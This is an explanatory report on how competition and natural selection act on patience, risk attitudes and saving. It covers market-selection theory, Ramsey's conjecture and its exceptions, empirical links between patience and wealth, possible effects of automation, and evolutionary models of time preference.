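# Which Preferences Survive Long-Run Competition: Patience, Attitudes to Risk and the Drive to Expand

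## What does it mean for a preference to survive competition?

Selection on preferences occurs when some agents' preferences make their holdings grow faster than others', so that those agents hold a rising share of the total. The agents may be people, families, firms, investment funds or biological lineages, and the holdings may be money, land or offspring. Economists have studied this mostly in financial markets, where they ask whether trading moves wealth towards investors of a particular kind. Evolutionary biologists, and economists who borrow their methods, ask which inherited attitudes lead to the most descendants. Most of this work concerns how heavily an agent weighs later satisfaction against satisfaction now, and how much risk it will bear.

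Even a small difference in growth rates, if it persists, eventually leaves the faster-growing investor with almost all the wealth. Suppose two investment funds start with the same amount of money, and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%, continuously compounded. After t years, the first fund is e^(0.03t) times its original size and the second is e^(0.02t) times its original size, so the first is e^(0.01t) times as large as the second. After 100 years, the first fund is 2.7 times as large and holds 73% of their combined wealth. After 500 years, it is about 148 times as large and holds more than 99%.

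After 500 years the slower fund is about 22,000 times as large as it was at the start, even though its share has collapsed. A head start would only have delayed that collapse. If the slower fund had begun with a thousand times as much money as its rival, the rival would still have caught up after about 690 years and then kept pulling ahead.

### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the logic its most general form. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. Carried over to preferences, the conditions are these:

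1. Agents differ in their preferences.
2. The difference lasts, either because the same agent keeps its preferences over time or because heirs and successors take them over.
3. The difference changes how fast holdings grow.

Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, and noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. A trust deed that binds each new generation of trustees would also meet the second condition. A fortune would fail it if the heirs' preferences were unrelated to the founder's. The money might grow quickly for forty years, but the preference that made it grow would have no lasting advantage.

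Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but if one divides faster, its share of the total population rises, just as the faster-growing fund's share does.

The third condition depends on the surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical in the mixture, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the raw materials held out, an hour at those rates would leave the mutant ahead by about 40,000 to one. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the inherited difference did not affect growth.

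In a market, each competitor's surroundings include the other competitors. The two funds above had constant growth rates, but actual returns depend on prices, which change as wealth shifts between competitors. The survey *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) cites a 1982 warning by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions. In an earlier model by Blume and Easley, in which firms invest out of past earnings, selection need not settle into a stable state, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

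### Shares of wealth and numbers of descendants

We also have to define winning, which in biology means leaving more descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example of selection acting directly on a preference. An individual can choose option A, which yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, or option B, which has those probabilities the other way round. Individuals with an innate preference for A average 5/3 offspring, and those with an innate preference for B average 4/3. These averages are growth factors, the numbers by which each type multiplies in one generation. If the two types start in equal numbers, those who prefer A outnumber those who prefer B by about nine to one after ten generations.

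Robson and Robalino add an individual with no inborn preference, who tries each option once and commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie. Because one trial of each is little evidence, this individual settles on B a third of the time. Its growth factor is about 1.56, against 1.67 for those born preferring A, who would be twice as numerous after ten generations. On this account, people inherit a desire for food and sex, which reflects the experience of many ancestors. They do not rely on counting their own children to learn what to want, because one lifetime produces too few.

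Finance measures survival by share of wealth, and the analogy with biology is limited. Blume and Easley (2008) insist in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that their models are economic, not biological, and they see no counterpart in a market to the transmission of genes. A trader's share can rise without any births or deaths, because the trader saves more than others or holds assets that pay off when other people's do not. Their main model has a fixed set of traders who live for ever, so it meets the second condition by assumption.

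The two measures can give opposite results. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* studied Chilean women past childbearing age. They had 2.7 children on average, and women of higher socioeconomic position had fewer. This is a correlation in one cohort and is not direct evidence about preferences. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of research on why families have become smaller, concludes that low fertility clearly does not maximise reproductive success. A taste for few children and large savings could therefore gain share of wealth while losing share of the population, so a claim that a preference "wins" is incomplete without the measure used.

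### How to describe a preference

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a rule that attaches a number to each outcome so that the agent's choices are the ones with the highest expected number. For an agent who consumes an amount c in each period, the standard form, which Blume and Easley use for their traders, is

U = E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …]

Here u is the satisfaction from one period's consumption, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on next period's satisfaction relative to this period's. The discount rate expresses the same attitude as the yearly percentage rate at which the weight on later satisfaction falls. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the yearly discount factor is about 0.97, and satisfaction a century away counts about 5%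 as much as satisfaction today. With a rate of 1%, it counts 37% as much. A patient agent has a low discount rate and a discount factor close to 1.

The curvature of u captures the agent's attitude to risk. Relative risk aversion, −c·u″(c)/u′(c), measures how strongly an agent avoids gambles over a share of its wealth. It is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. At 0, the agent is risk neutral and cares only about the average outcome. At 1, it has logarithmic utility, so it values each doubling of consumption equally, whatever the starting level.

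Three agents with $100,000 each can toss a fair coin that will either double their money or halve it. The average result is $125,000, and the first agent, who is risk-neutral, values the gamble at that amount. The second has logarithmic utility and is indifferent between tossing and declining, since one doubling offsets one halving. The third has a relative risk aversion of 2, values the gamble at only $80,000, and declines. If such offers come every year, the agents' fortunes will take very different paths, even if their beliefs about the coin are identical.

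### Surviving, vanishing and dominating

An agent vanishes if its share of the total falls towards zero over time, survives if its share stays above some positive level, and dominates if its share rises towards one. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) defines vanishing and survival this way for shares of wealth. The 2% fund vanishes even though it never stops growing. Two funds that both grow at 3% survive, and neither dominates.

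Authors define survival differently, and the differences matter when theorems seem to disagree. Blume and Easley use consumption instead of wealth and count a trader as a survivor if the trader's consumption keeps returning to a positive level, even at ever longer intervals. They call such a trader negligible if the fraction of time spent above any given share shrinks to zero. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) uses a looser test, under which a trader survives if the trader's share of total consumption has a positive probability of staying above zero. Unless otherwise stated, "survive", "vanish" and "dominate" in this report refer to shares and hold with probability one.

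A result holds almost surely, or with probability one, when the histories in which it fails have a combined probability of zero. A result in expectation describes the average over all possible histories, which a few extremely rare and lucky histories can pull far from what happens in nearly all the others.

### Alchian, Friedman and the survival of the profitable

The idea entered economics through a dispute about firms. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to maximise profit as textbooks describe. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed but argued that this mattered little. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and managers cannot use the rule "maximise profit" to choose between a high average with a wide spread and a lower average with a narrow one. But the firms that stay in business are those that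 make profits, whether through reasoning or luck.

Alchian illustrated the point with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be moving a day later, although none of them planned their route. An onlooker might well credit the survivors with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the travellers still moving would be the ones on that road, even though no driver had changed route.

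Luck can also look like skill for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair playing until their scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence that its methods are good, unless we know how many firms started alongside it and what risks they took.

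Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he reasoned that a business prospers whenever its behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation, and otherwise tends to lose resources. He applied similar reasoning to speculators in an essay on exchange rates, which *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2010) contrasts with the views of John Maynard Keynes. Friedman argued that speculators can make prices less stable only if on average they sell when prices are low and buy when they are high. People who do that lose money, so poor forecasters would in time have little left to trade with. Blume and Easley describe market selection as an old Chicago School argument that people often wrongly credit to Friedman, and they credit Eugene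 Fama and Paul Cootner with working out its implications for asset prices.

Keynes had already raised a difficulty in the 1930s. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to price it at 20 in three months. A speculator can profit by predicting what other speculators will do, and the resulting prices may have little to do with what the assets will earn. Bad forecasters still lose in Keynes's market, but they lose because they misjudge market opinion.

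A different objection to the claim about firms comes from a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, described in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey. In the model, firms maximise the expected discounted value of their future dividends. They therefore pay out earnings above a certain level, which caps their reserves, and eventually a long run of losses bankrupts them. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving forever. Profit in Alchian's sense, which a firm has made and kept, is therefore a safer guide to survival than the maximisation that Friedman read into it. Formal theorems about which traders survive came decades after Alchian and Friedman wrote.

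### Selection acts on behaviour

Competition changes agents' shares through their actions, so their reasons matter only insofar as they affect those actions. In one of Blume and Easley's models, traders with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of β maximize their utility by consuming a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and investing the rest. If β is 0.97, such a trader spends 3%. A trust whose deed orders the trustees to spend 3% a year will have the same wealth at every date if it buys the same assets. So will a miser who dislikes spending but happens to spend 3%. Competition will not separate the three, however long it lasts, and for the same reason agents with quite different values may be able to copy a winning strategy.

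Whether the three differ in preference depends on what a preference is. Robson and Robalino distinguish utility as a device for describing choices from utility as measurable brain activity that drives them. On the first view, agents who would choose alike in every situation have the same preferences by definition, while on the second their preferences may still differ. A change of circumstances could reveal a difference among the three, since the trust would keep spending 3% after a shock that led the other two to spend less.

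Agents' reports of their own behaviour are also a poor guide. Alchian imagined a rise in wages after which every employer truthfully reports that the firm has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average ratio of labour to capital falls even though no firm has changed its own ratio.

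Selection can only work on the behaviours present, and Alchian compared it to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A year later, Stephen Enke made the stronger claim that, with active competition and enough time, only firms that had come close to the best possible position would remain. That holds if at least one firm is behaving close to optimally, which Alchian had been careful not to assume.

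## Do the most patient savers end up owning everything?

A household that cares more about later satisfaction will, other things being equal, save more of its income, so we might expect competition over wealth to favour patience. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey ended *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) by conjecturing that if people discount the future at different rates, society will divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the highest level of enjoyment anyone could obtain.

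Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that Ramsey's argument applied only to an economy in which consumption and wealth had stopped changing. Economists now usually read the conjecture as a prediction that an economy will reach this division from any starting point. Whether this much stronger claim is true depends on who can borrow, who inherits and what workers earn.

### The rule for optimal saving

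A household that saves optimally cannot gain by moving a dollar of spending from one year to another. Suppose it has logarithmic utility and consumes c this year and c′ next year. Giving up a dollar now costs it 1/c in satisfaction. At an interest rate r, the dollar becomes 1 + r dollars next year, and each of those is worth β/c′ from today's standpoint. The loss and the gain balance when

c′/c = β(1 + r)

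In continuous time, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) write the rule in the appendix to *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* as

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/θ

where ρ is the discount rate and θ is relative risk aversion. With logarithmic utility θ is 1, so consumption grows at r − ρ.

Suppose two such households have discount rates of 2% and 3% and can borrow and lend freely at the same interest rate, r. The patient household's consumption grows at r − 2% a year and the impatient one's at r − 3%, so the ratio of the patient household's consumption to the other's grows at 1% a year, whatever the interest rate is. If r is 5%, both households consume more each year. If r is 2.5%, the patient household's consumption rises by 0.5% a year while the other's falls by 0.5%.

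The impatient household consumes more for about the first 40 years. With logarithmic utility, a household's annual spending equals its discount rate times its total wealth, which includes the present value of its future wages. If each household starts with a total of $1 million, the impatient one initially spends at a rate of $30,000 a year and the patient one at $20,000. After 100 years the patient household consumes 1.8 times as much as the impatient one, and after 500 years 99 times as much. By then the impatient household has borrowed so heavily against its future wages that nearly all of them go to its creditors.

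The impatient household chose to consume early, so no one has cheated it. Hayashi (2020), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, notes that if two households start with equal capital and earnings, neither would prefer the other's whole path of consumption to its own. He finds the outcome harder to defend when a "household" is really a family line, because nobody chooses the family or generation they are born into.

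The interest rate does not affect the comparison only because the two households have the same relative risk aversion. If both had a relative risk aversion of 2, the ratio would grow half as fast. If their risk aversion differs, patience alone does not determine whose consumption grows faster, and the less patient household's can grow faster. At an interest rate of 6%, a household with a discount rate of 2% and a relative risk aversion of 3 raises its consumption by 1.3% a year, while one with a discount rate of 3% and logarithmic utility raises it by 3%.

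### When households cannot borrow

Few people can borrow against everything they will ever earn, so Robert Becker (1980) studied an economy in which households earn wages and can save but not borrow. As capital accumulates in his model, each additional machine adds less to output, so the interest rate falls.

While the interest rate is above 2%, the household with a discount rate of 2% has a reason to keep saving. At exactly 2%, it is content to keep its wealth constant. That return is too low for the household with a discount rate of 3%, so it spends more than its income until its savings run out, then lives on its wages. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, explains that a household keeps a constant, positive amount of wealth only if the interest rate equals its discount rate, and one interest rate cannot equal two discount rates. The interest rate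 settles at the lowest discount rate in the population, and the most patient household owns all the capital.

Even if the most patient household ends up owning all the wealth, the others can still consume out of their wages. Suppose that 100 households earn equal wages, that one has a discount rate of 2% and the rest 3%, and that capital does not wear out and always earns a third of total income. The patient household ends up with that third plus its own wages, or about 34% of all income, which is 51 times as much as any other household. The other 99 end up with no wealth but together still consume 66% of output, so whether they survive depends on whether we measure shares of wealth or of consumption.

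They also gain from the patient household's saving. If everyone had a discount rate of 3%, the interest rate would settle at 3% and the economy would have less capital. In the same example, one household with a discount rate of 2% eventually raises the capital stock by 84% and everyone's wages by 22%.

According to Mitra and Sorger, Truman Bewley (1982) proved that in an economy with free borrowing, every household except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite time. This cannot happen with logarithmic utility, because the value of a little more consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The two households in the earlier calculation therefore approach this outcome but never reach it.

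Becker had shown only that his economy has one resting point, at which the most patient household owns everything. Mitra and Sorger proved that the economy reaches that point if time is continuous, as Ramsey had assumed. From any starting distribution of capital, there is a date after which the most patient household owns the entire capital stock, though the proof does not show how far away that date is. Interest rates, wages and consumption then converge to their values at the resting point. The proof assumes that one household is more patient than all the others, and that all households live for ever, foresee every future wage and interest rate, and are too small to influence prices.

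Becker's model divides time into separate periods, and its economy need not settle down. Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that every impatient household must run out of capital again and again, but it may own some in between. In an example by Michael Stern, every household keeps returning to a substantial positive holding. In another, from 2012, the most patient household itself repeatedly runs out. The continuous model has the same kinds of households and firms, so these cycles come from the enforced wait between decisions and are a weak reason to expect impatient people to keep their wealth.

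### What lets impatient people keep wealth

Changing the assumptions about households gives stronger reasons to doubt that the most patient end up owning everything. Becker's result depends on households with different fixed discount rates all facing the same interest rate. If a household's discount rate, or the return it receives, changes with its wealth, several households can each reach a level of wealth at which the two are equal.

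Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey (1984) assumed that people become less patient as they grow richer. Suppose one household's discount rate is 1% plus 0.2 percentage points for every $10,000 it consumes in a year, and another's is 2% plus the same addition. At an interest rate of 3%, the first household settles at consuming $100,000 a year and the second at $50,000. If either gets richer than that, it becomes impatient enough to spend the excess. The household that is more patient at any given level of consumption ends up richer, but it does not own everything.

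This depends on a doubtful assumption about how people behave. Andolfatto and Redekop object in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (1998) that wealthy people show no tendency to accumulate less as they get richer. Irving Fisher suggested in 1930 that the rich are more patient, and Hayashi considers this the more natural reading of the evidence. If wealth makes people more patient, a small lead in wealth tends to grow.

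In Hayashi's own model, households can spend money to become more patient, for example on education, and their patience decays if they stop. Households that start with enough patience and capital keep investing in both and grow rich. Those that start below the threshold stop investing in patience, become less patient and run down their wealth. The population again splits into Ramsey's two classes, at least where the return on capital falls only slowly as capital accumulates. But two households that differ only in their starting wealth can end up in different classes, so the patience of the rich is partly a result of their wealth.

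People may also want wealth for itself, as a source of status or as an end in its own right. Suen adds this motive to Becker's model. A household then keeps its wealth constant when

discount rate = interest rate + extra yearly satisfaction from owning one more dollar

with the last term measured in dollars of consumption. If the interest rate settles at 1%, a household with a discount rate of 2% holds wealth up to the point where the pleasure of owning another dollar is worth one cent a year. A household with a rate of 3% stops where it is worth two cents. In a simple version of the model, where this pleasure is inversely proportional to the ratio of wealth to consumption, the patient household's wealth equals twice as many years of its own consumption as the other's. Suen's calibrated model produces a large group with little wealth and a very small group of extremely wealthy people, as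 in the United States. Making the taste for wealth stronger reduces inequality, because it gives impatient people a reason to hold on to what they have.

Competition rewards saving, and patience is only one possible motive for it. In Suen's model, everyone has the same taste for wealth. If only the impatient household had that taste, and strongly enough, it would keep saving after the interest rate fell below 2%, and the patient household would be the one to run out of capital.

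Taxes, like changing preferences, can prevent the most patient households from ending up with all the wealth. Suen cites a 1997 model by Pierre-Daniel Sarte in which a progressive tax has this effect. If capital earns 4% before tax, a rich household that pays half of its return in tax keeps 2%, and a poorer one that pays a quarter keeps 3%. If the rich household's discount rate is 2% and the poorer one's is 3%, both can hold capital indefinitely.

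All these models assume that a household lasts for ever. Andolfatto and Redekop let people die at random and leave their fortunes to heirs whose patience is drawn afresh, with no connection to that of their parents. A person in their model accumulates capital if

β ≥ 1/[(1 + r)(1 − d)]

where r is the interest rate after depreciation and d is the yearly chance of death. With an interest rate of 4% and a 2% chance of death, the threshold is a discount factor of about 0.98. People above it build up capital and, if they live long enough, retire on their investment income. People below it spend what they inherited and, if they live long enough, have only their wages left. For any given wage and interest rate, the distribution of wealth settles into a stable shape in which patient people are richer on average but no type owns everything. Preferences here fail the second condition for selection,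 because heirs do not take them over.

In real families, children inherit some of their parents' patience, but not all of it. *How Important is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?* (2005) infers how much discount rates vary between people from the way wealth inequality changes with age. In its model, this variation raises the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.06 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). It also raises the richest 1%'s share of wealth by 3 to 13 percentage points. The effects are larger when people leave large bequests out of concern for their heirs and when patience persists strongly from parent to child.

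Differences in patience can also shape the largest fortunes without giving one type of saver all the wealth. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) proves that, in a model with several types of saver, the distribution of wealth has a Pareto tail if and only if the types have different discount factors. A Pareto tail means that very large fortunes are far more common than under a bell curve.

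A growing population creates a further exception. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new households enter the economy with no capital and assume that existing households disregard the newcomers' welfare. They show that the economy has exactly one stationary state, measured per head, if capital and labour are substitutes in production and each household's relative risk aversion does not vary with its consumption. In that state, either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or less patient households own some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

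Newcomers bring down average wealth, so the average can stay constant only if established patient households keep getting richer. For that, the interest rate must stay above their discount rate of 2%. If it also stays above 3%, households with a discount rate of 3% will save too. With logarithmic utility and no technical progress, each patient household's total wealth grows at r − 2%, where r is the interest rate, and the population must grow faster than that. An interest rate above 3% therefore requires the population to grow by more than 1% a year. Whether the outcome is mixed depends on how population growth compares with the gap between the two discount rates.

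### Evidence that patient people are richer

Epper and colleagues tested the link between patience and wealth in about 3,600 middle-aged Danes. Participants chose online between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, with real money at stake. The researchers matched each person's choices to administrative records of their wealth from 2001 to 2015 and sorted the participants into three equal groups by patience.

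Throughout the 15 years, the most patient third ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution of their age group than the least patient third. The difference in average wealth was 215,000 kroner (about $33,000), roughly half of median wealth. Epper and colleagues found that patience predicted a person's rank as well as education did, and half as well as parental wealth did.

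Patient people might be richer for reasons other than saving, such as higher pay or richer parents. Controlling for 70 other variables, including income, school grades, parental wealth and attitudes to risk, left three-quarters of the association. Patience made little difference to wealth among people with few liquid assets, who were probably unable to borrow. This fits Becker's model if they could not run their wealth down any further. At the 95th percentile of wealth, the association was about three times the average.

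Wealth could instead make people patient, as in Hayashi's model. The study tested this using 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955 who had answered a survey question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Their answers still predicted their wealth some thirty years later, so middle-aged wealth is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But growing up in a rich family could affect both patience and later wealth, and the study cannot rule out every other cause because patience can't be assigned at random.

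A gap of 6 or 7 percentiles is much smaller than the division between Ramsey's two classes, but one working life is a short time for this process. Even with free borrowing and logarithmic utility, a difference of one percentage point in discount rates gives the patient household only 35% more total wealth after thirty years. The Danish data show that patient people hold more wealth, which is the first step of the mechanism, but they cannot show whether the gap keeps widening over generations. That depends on whether children inherit patience along with money.

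Comparisons between countries also link patience to wealth. Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, in *Patience and Comparative Development*, used survey data from 76 countries and found that patience goes with higher income and more accumulated capital across countries, regions and individuals. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances* reports that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting current account surpluses and so accumulate foreign assets. This resembles the case of free borrowing, with patient nations lending to impatient ones. But countries differ in so many other ways that these correlations are weaker evidence about saving than the Danish study.

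### If machines replace labour

In Becker's model, impatient people own nothing, but wages protect them. Capital needs workers, so when patient people save, everyone's pay rises. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that automation could remove this protection. They are responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that the wealth of the rich tends to outgrow everyone else's unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution prevent it.

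They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when capital grew faster than the number of workers, the return on capital fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

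If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, capital could grow without running short of workers. The return on capital would no longer fall towards the lowest discount rate, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital. Suppose the interest rate stays at 10% and our two households, with logarithmic utility and equal capital, live entirely on investment income. The patient household's wealth grows at 8% a year and the impatient one's at 7%. The impatient household keeps getting richer, but its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero, like that of the slower of the two investment funds. Its share of consumption also shrinks towards zero, even though it never borrows.

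Trammell and Patel estimate that full automation would push the Gini coefficient of income to about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Differences in saving would raise it further. The coefficient is now 0.42 in the United States, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Without redistribution, they expect nearly everything to go to those who start out richest, who are most patient or save as if they were, who take risks roughly in line with the Kelly rule, and who can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Starting wealth matters because large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. A patient person with little money might therefore never catch up with a less patient billionaire.

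Automation would also weaken some of the exceptions to Ramsey's conjecture. Newcomers without capital can build it up only if they have wages to save. Heirs who squander a fortune have so far been an important limit on dynasties, but Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts more often to prevent this, because a family without wages could almost never recover from a spending spree. A steeply progressive tax on capital could still hold the patient back, as in Sarte's model, and so could a law requiring everyone to spend some minimum fraction of their wealth. But owners can move capital to countries with neither policy.

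Critics have mostly attacked the premises. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes both that labour's share of income will go to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about such futures often depend on assumptions that their authors have not stated or even noticed. One such assumption is that property rights survive. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that today's stable property law would survive in a world where AI does everything, and expects people to keep finding new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them.

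The prediction about labour can at least be tested with measurements. In an interview for Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to tell whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself without workers. If it is not, wages will keep supporting people who own nothing.

A reader who replied beneath Trammell and Patel's essay raised two objections that would apply even after full automation. The first is that AI systems might come to own most of the capital, in which case the patience of today's rich families would matter little. The second is that people's preferences shouldn't be treated as fixed, since culture shapes them and may change them. A dynasty could then keep its fortune for centuries but lose the patience that built it.

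## How patient does natural selection make living things?

In a contest over wealth, a saver gains share by spending less, because spending adds nothing to the fortune. But a parent who uses food to have a child now, rather than later, gains a descendant who will have children sooner. Selection on numbers of descendants therefore need not produce a discount rate of zero.

Suppose every woman in one family line has two daughters at the age of 20, every woman in another has two at 30, and all the daughters live to do the same. After 120 years, the first line has grown 64-fold and the second 16-fold. To keep up, the women who wait until 30 would need an average of 2.83 daughters each, which is 41% more. Spread over the ten-year delay, that 41% is 3.5% a year, compounded, which is exactly the rate at which the first line grows.

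In a population of constant size, a later birth would count as much as an earlier one. In a shrinking population, it would count for more, because it would make up a larger share of a smaller total. But a woman who waits also risks dying before she gives birth, whether the population is growing, constant or shrinking.

### Population growth plus mortality

Robson and Robalino derive the discount rate from the Euler–Lotka equation of demography. Suppose individuals live for at most three periods and have x₁, x₂ and x₃ offspring on average at ages 1, 2 and 3. A newborn survives to age 1 with probability S₀, a one-year-old survives to age 2 with probability S₁, and a two-year-old survives to age 3 with probability S₂. The population eventually settles into steady growth by a factor λ each period, where

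1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³

Each term is the number of offspring a newborn can expect to have at that age, divided by how much the population will have grown by then. Selection favours the type with the highest λ, so two types do equally well if their birth schedules give the same λ. Giving up one birth at age 1 lowers the right-hand side by S₀/λ, and an extra birth at age 2 raises it by S₀S₁/λ². To break even, a parent therefore needs λ/S₁ births at age 2 for each birth lost at age 1. If survival is the same at every age, this gives

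discount rate = ln(λ/S) = population growth rate + death rate

In a population growing 1% a year with a 2% annual death rate, a birth counts for about 3% less with each year of delay. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions over time in evolution, economics and machine learning, likewise reports that hazards, uncertainty and background growth each add to the discount rate.

People choose when to eat more often than they choose when to have children. If food eaten at a given age raises fertility at that age, selection will favour preferences that discount the benefit of food at the same rate as births. Patience could matter even to foragers, who could store very little, because they shared food between generations. Robson and Robalino point out that children in such societies consume far more than they produce, with adults making up the difference. Those children later feed the next generation,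 so sharing moves consumption across a lifetime much as a loan would.

Over the long run, population growth must have averaged almost exactly zero, because even 1% a year would multiply a population by more than 400 million in 2,000 years. That leaves mortality as the main source of discounting. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates based on modern hunter-gatherers that the yearly death rate in our evolutionary past ranged from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty.

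A population with a high death rate can maintain its size only if it also has a high birth rate. Robson and Robalino therefore expect impatience in peoples whose ancestors had many children and died young. They propose checking whether Sweden, whose people are unusually patient in surveys, had low mortality and fertility in the past, and whether Egypt, whose people are impatient, had high levels of both. Individuals may also adjust to their surroundings within a lifetime. Robson and Samuelson mention a finding that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tend to have children earlier.

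### Saving for later generations

In 1990, Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked how much each generation would save for the next if natural selection had shaped its preferences. They concluded that it would save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest consumption that every generation can sustain (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*).

Suppose a family line grows by 1% a year. To keep its capital per head constant, it must save one cent a year for every dollar it owns. If an extra dollar of capital earns three cents a year, owning it leaves two more cents for consumption every year. If it earns only half a cent, the line would consume more in the long run by owning less capital. Long-run consumption is highest when an extra dollar earns 1%, the line's growth rate. In a poor population, better-fed people leave more descendants, so lines that save much more or much less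 than this level of capital requires fall behind.

The discount rate in this model therefore equals the population growth rate. Each later individual counts for less because they are a smaller part of a larger population, but all generations count equally. Hansson and Stuart use population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins notes that the upper end of this range assumes preferences can evolve within a few centuries. He also notes that Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

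Hansson and Stuart argued that harsh environments select for stronger preferences for work and saving. A harsh climate keeps the population sparse, so each person works more and owns more capital. They suggested this could explain why regions with harsh winters were the first to escape the Malthusian trap, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output. But those regions later became densely populated, so Collins thinks the explanation might work only if the first settlers' preferences formed when the land was nearly empty and have changed little since.

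### Rogers and the half-related child

Hansson and Stuart treated parents and children as genetically identical. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers instead modelled children who carry only half of each parent's genes. He assumed that human time preferences had reached an evolutionary equilibrium, in which no mutation that changed them could spread.

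A mother of 25 can eat some food now, which would raise her chance of survival by one percentage point, or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds at 25. The daughter will then have as many births ahead of her as her mother has now, so the same gain in survival would add as many expected births for either of them. But if a rare gene leads the mother to save, her daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying it. For the gene to avoid becoming rarer, the investment must therefore raise the daughter's chance of survival by at least two percentage points.

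If the population is growing, the daughter's gain must be larger still, because each descendant will be a smaller part of the total. Over a generation of T years, growth at a rate p raises the required gain to 2e^(pT) percentage points. Rogers assumed that mother and daughter are equally well off at 25, so that extra food does as much for one as for the other. The investment must then multiply the food by the same factor. At an interest rate i, it multiplies it by e^(iT), so the mother breaks even when

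e^(iT) = 2e^(pT), or i = (ln 2)/T + p

Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records of 1906 and assumed no population growth, which gives a rate of 2.4% a year. He considered this close to long-run real interest rates. Grandchildren do not change the yearly rate, since they carry a quarter of the investor's genes and come two generations later. In Hansson and Stuart's model, the child carries all the parent's genes, so the ln 2 term disappears and only population growth remains.

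### Is it ageing that makes parents discount?

One objection is that this argument depends on ageing, not relatedness. A mother who could use the food just as well in 29 years' time would keep it for herself rather than give it to a half-relative, because all her genes would benefit. Rogers's equations support this. When the investor is also the recipient and the population is constant, she discounts only because she will have fewer births ahead of her. At 54 she will have almost none, so she does better to pass the food on.

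The objection is partly right. Ageing explains why the mother gives the food away, but she would not discount by half if her daughter carried all her genes. The daughter would then be a perfect replacement with a whole reproductive life ahead of her, so the mother would lose nothing by the transfer. The one-half discount requires both that the parent can no longer make good use of the resources and that whoever takes them over is only half related to her. Death, like ageing, meets the first condition.

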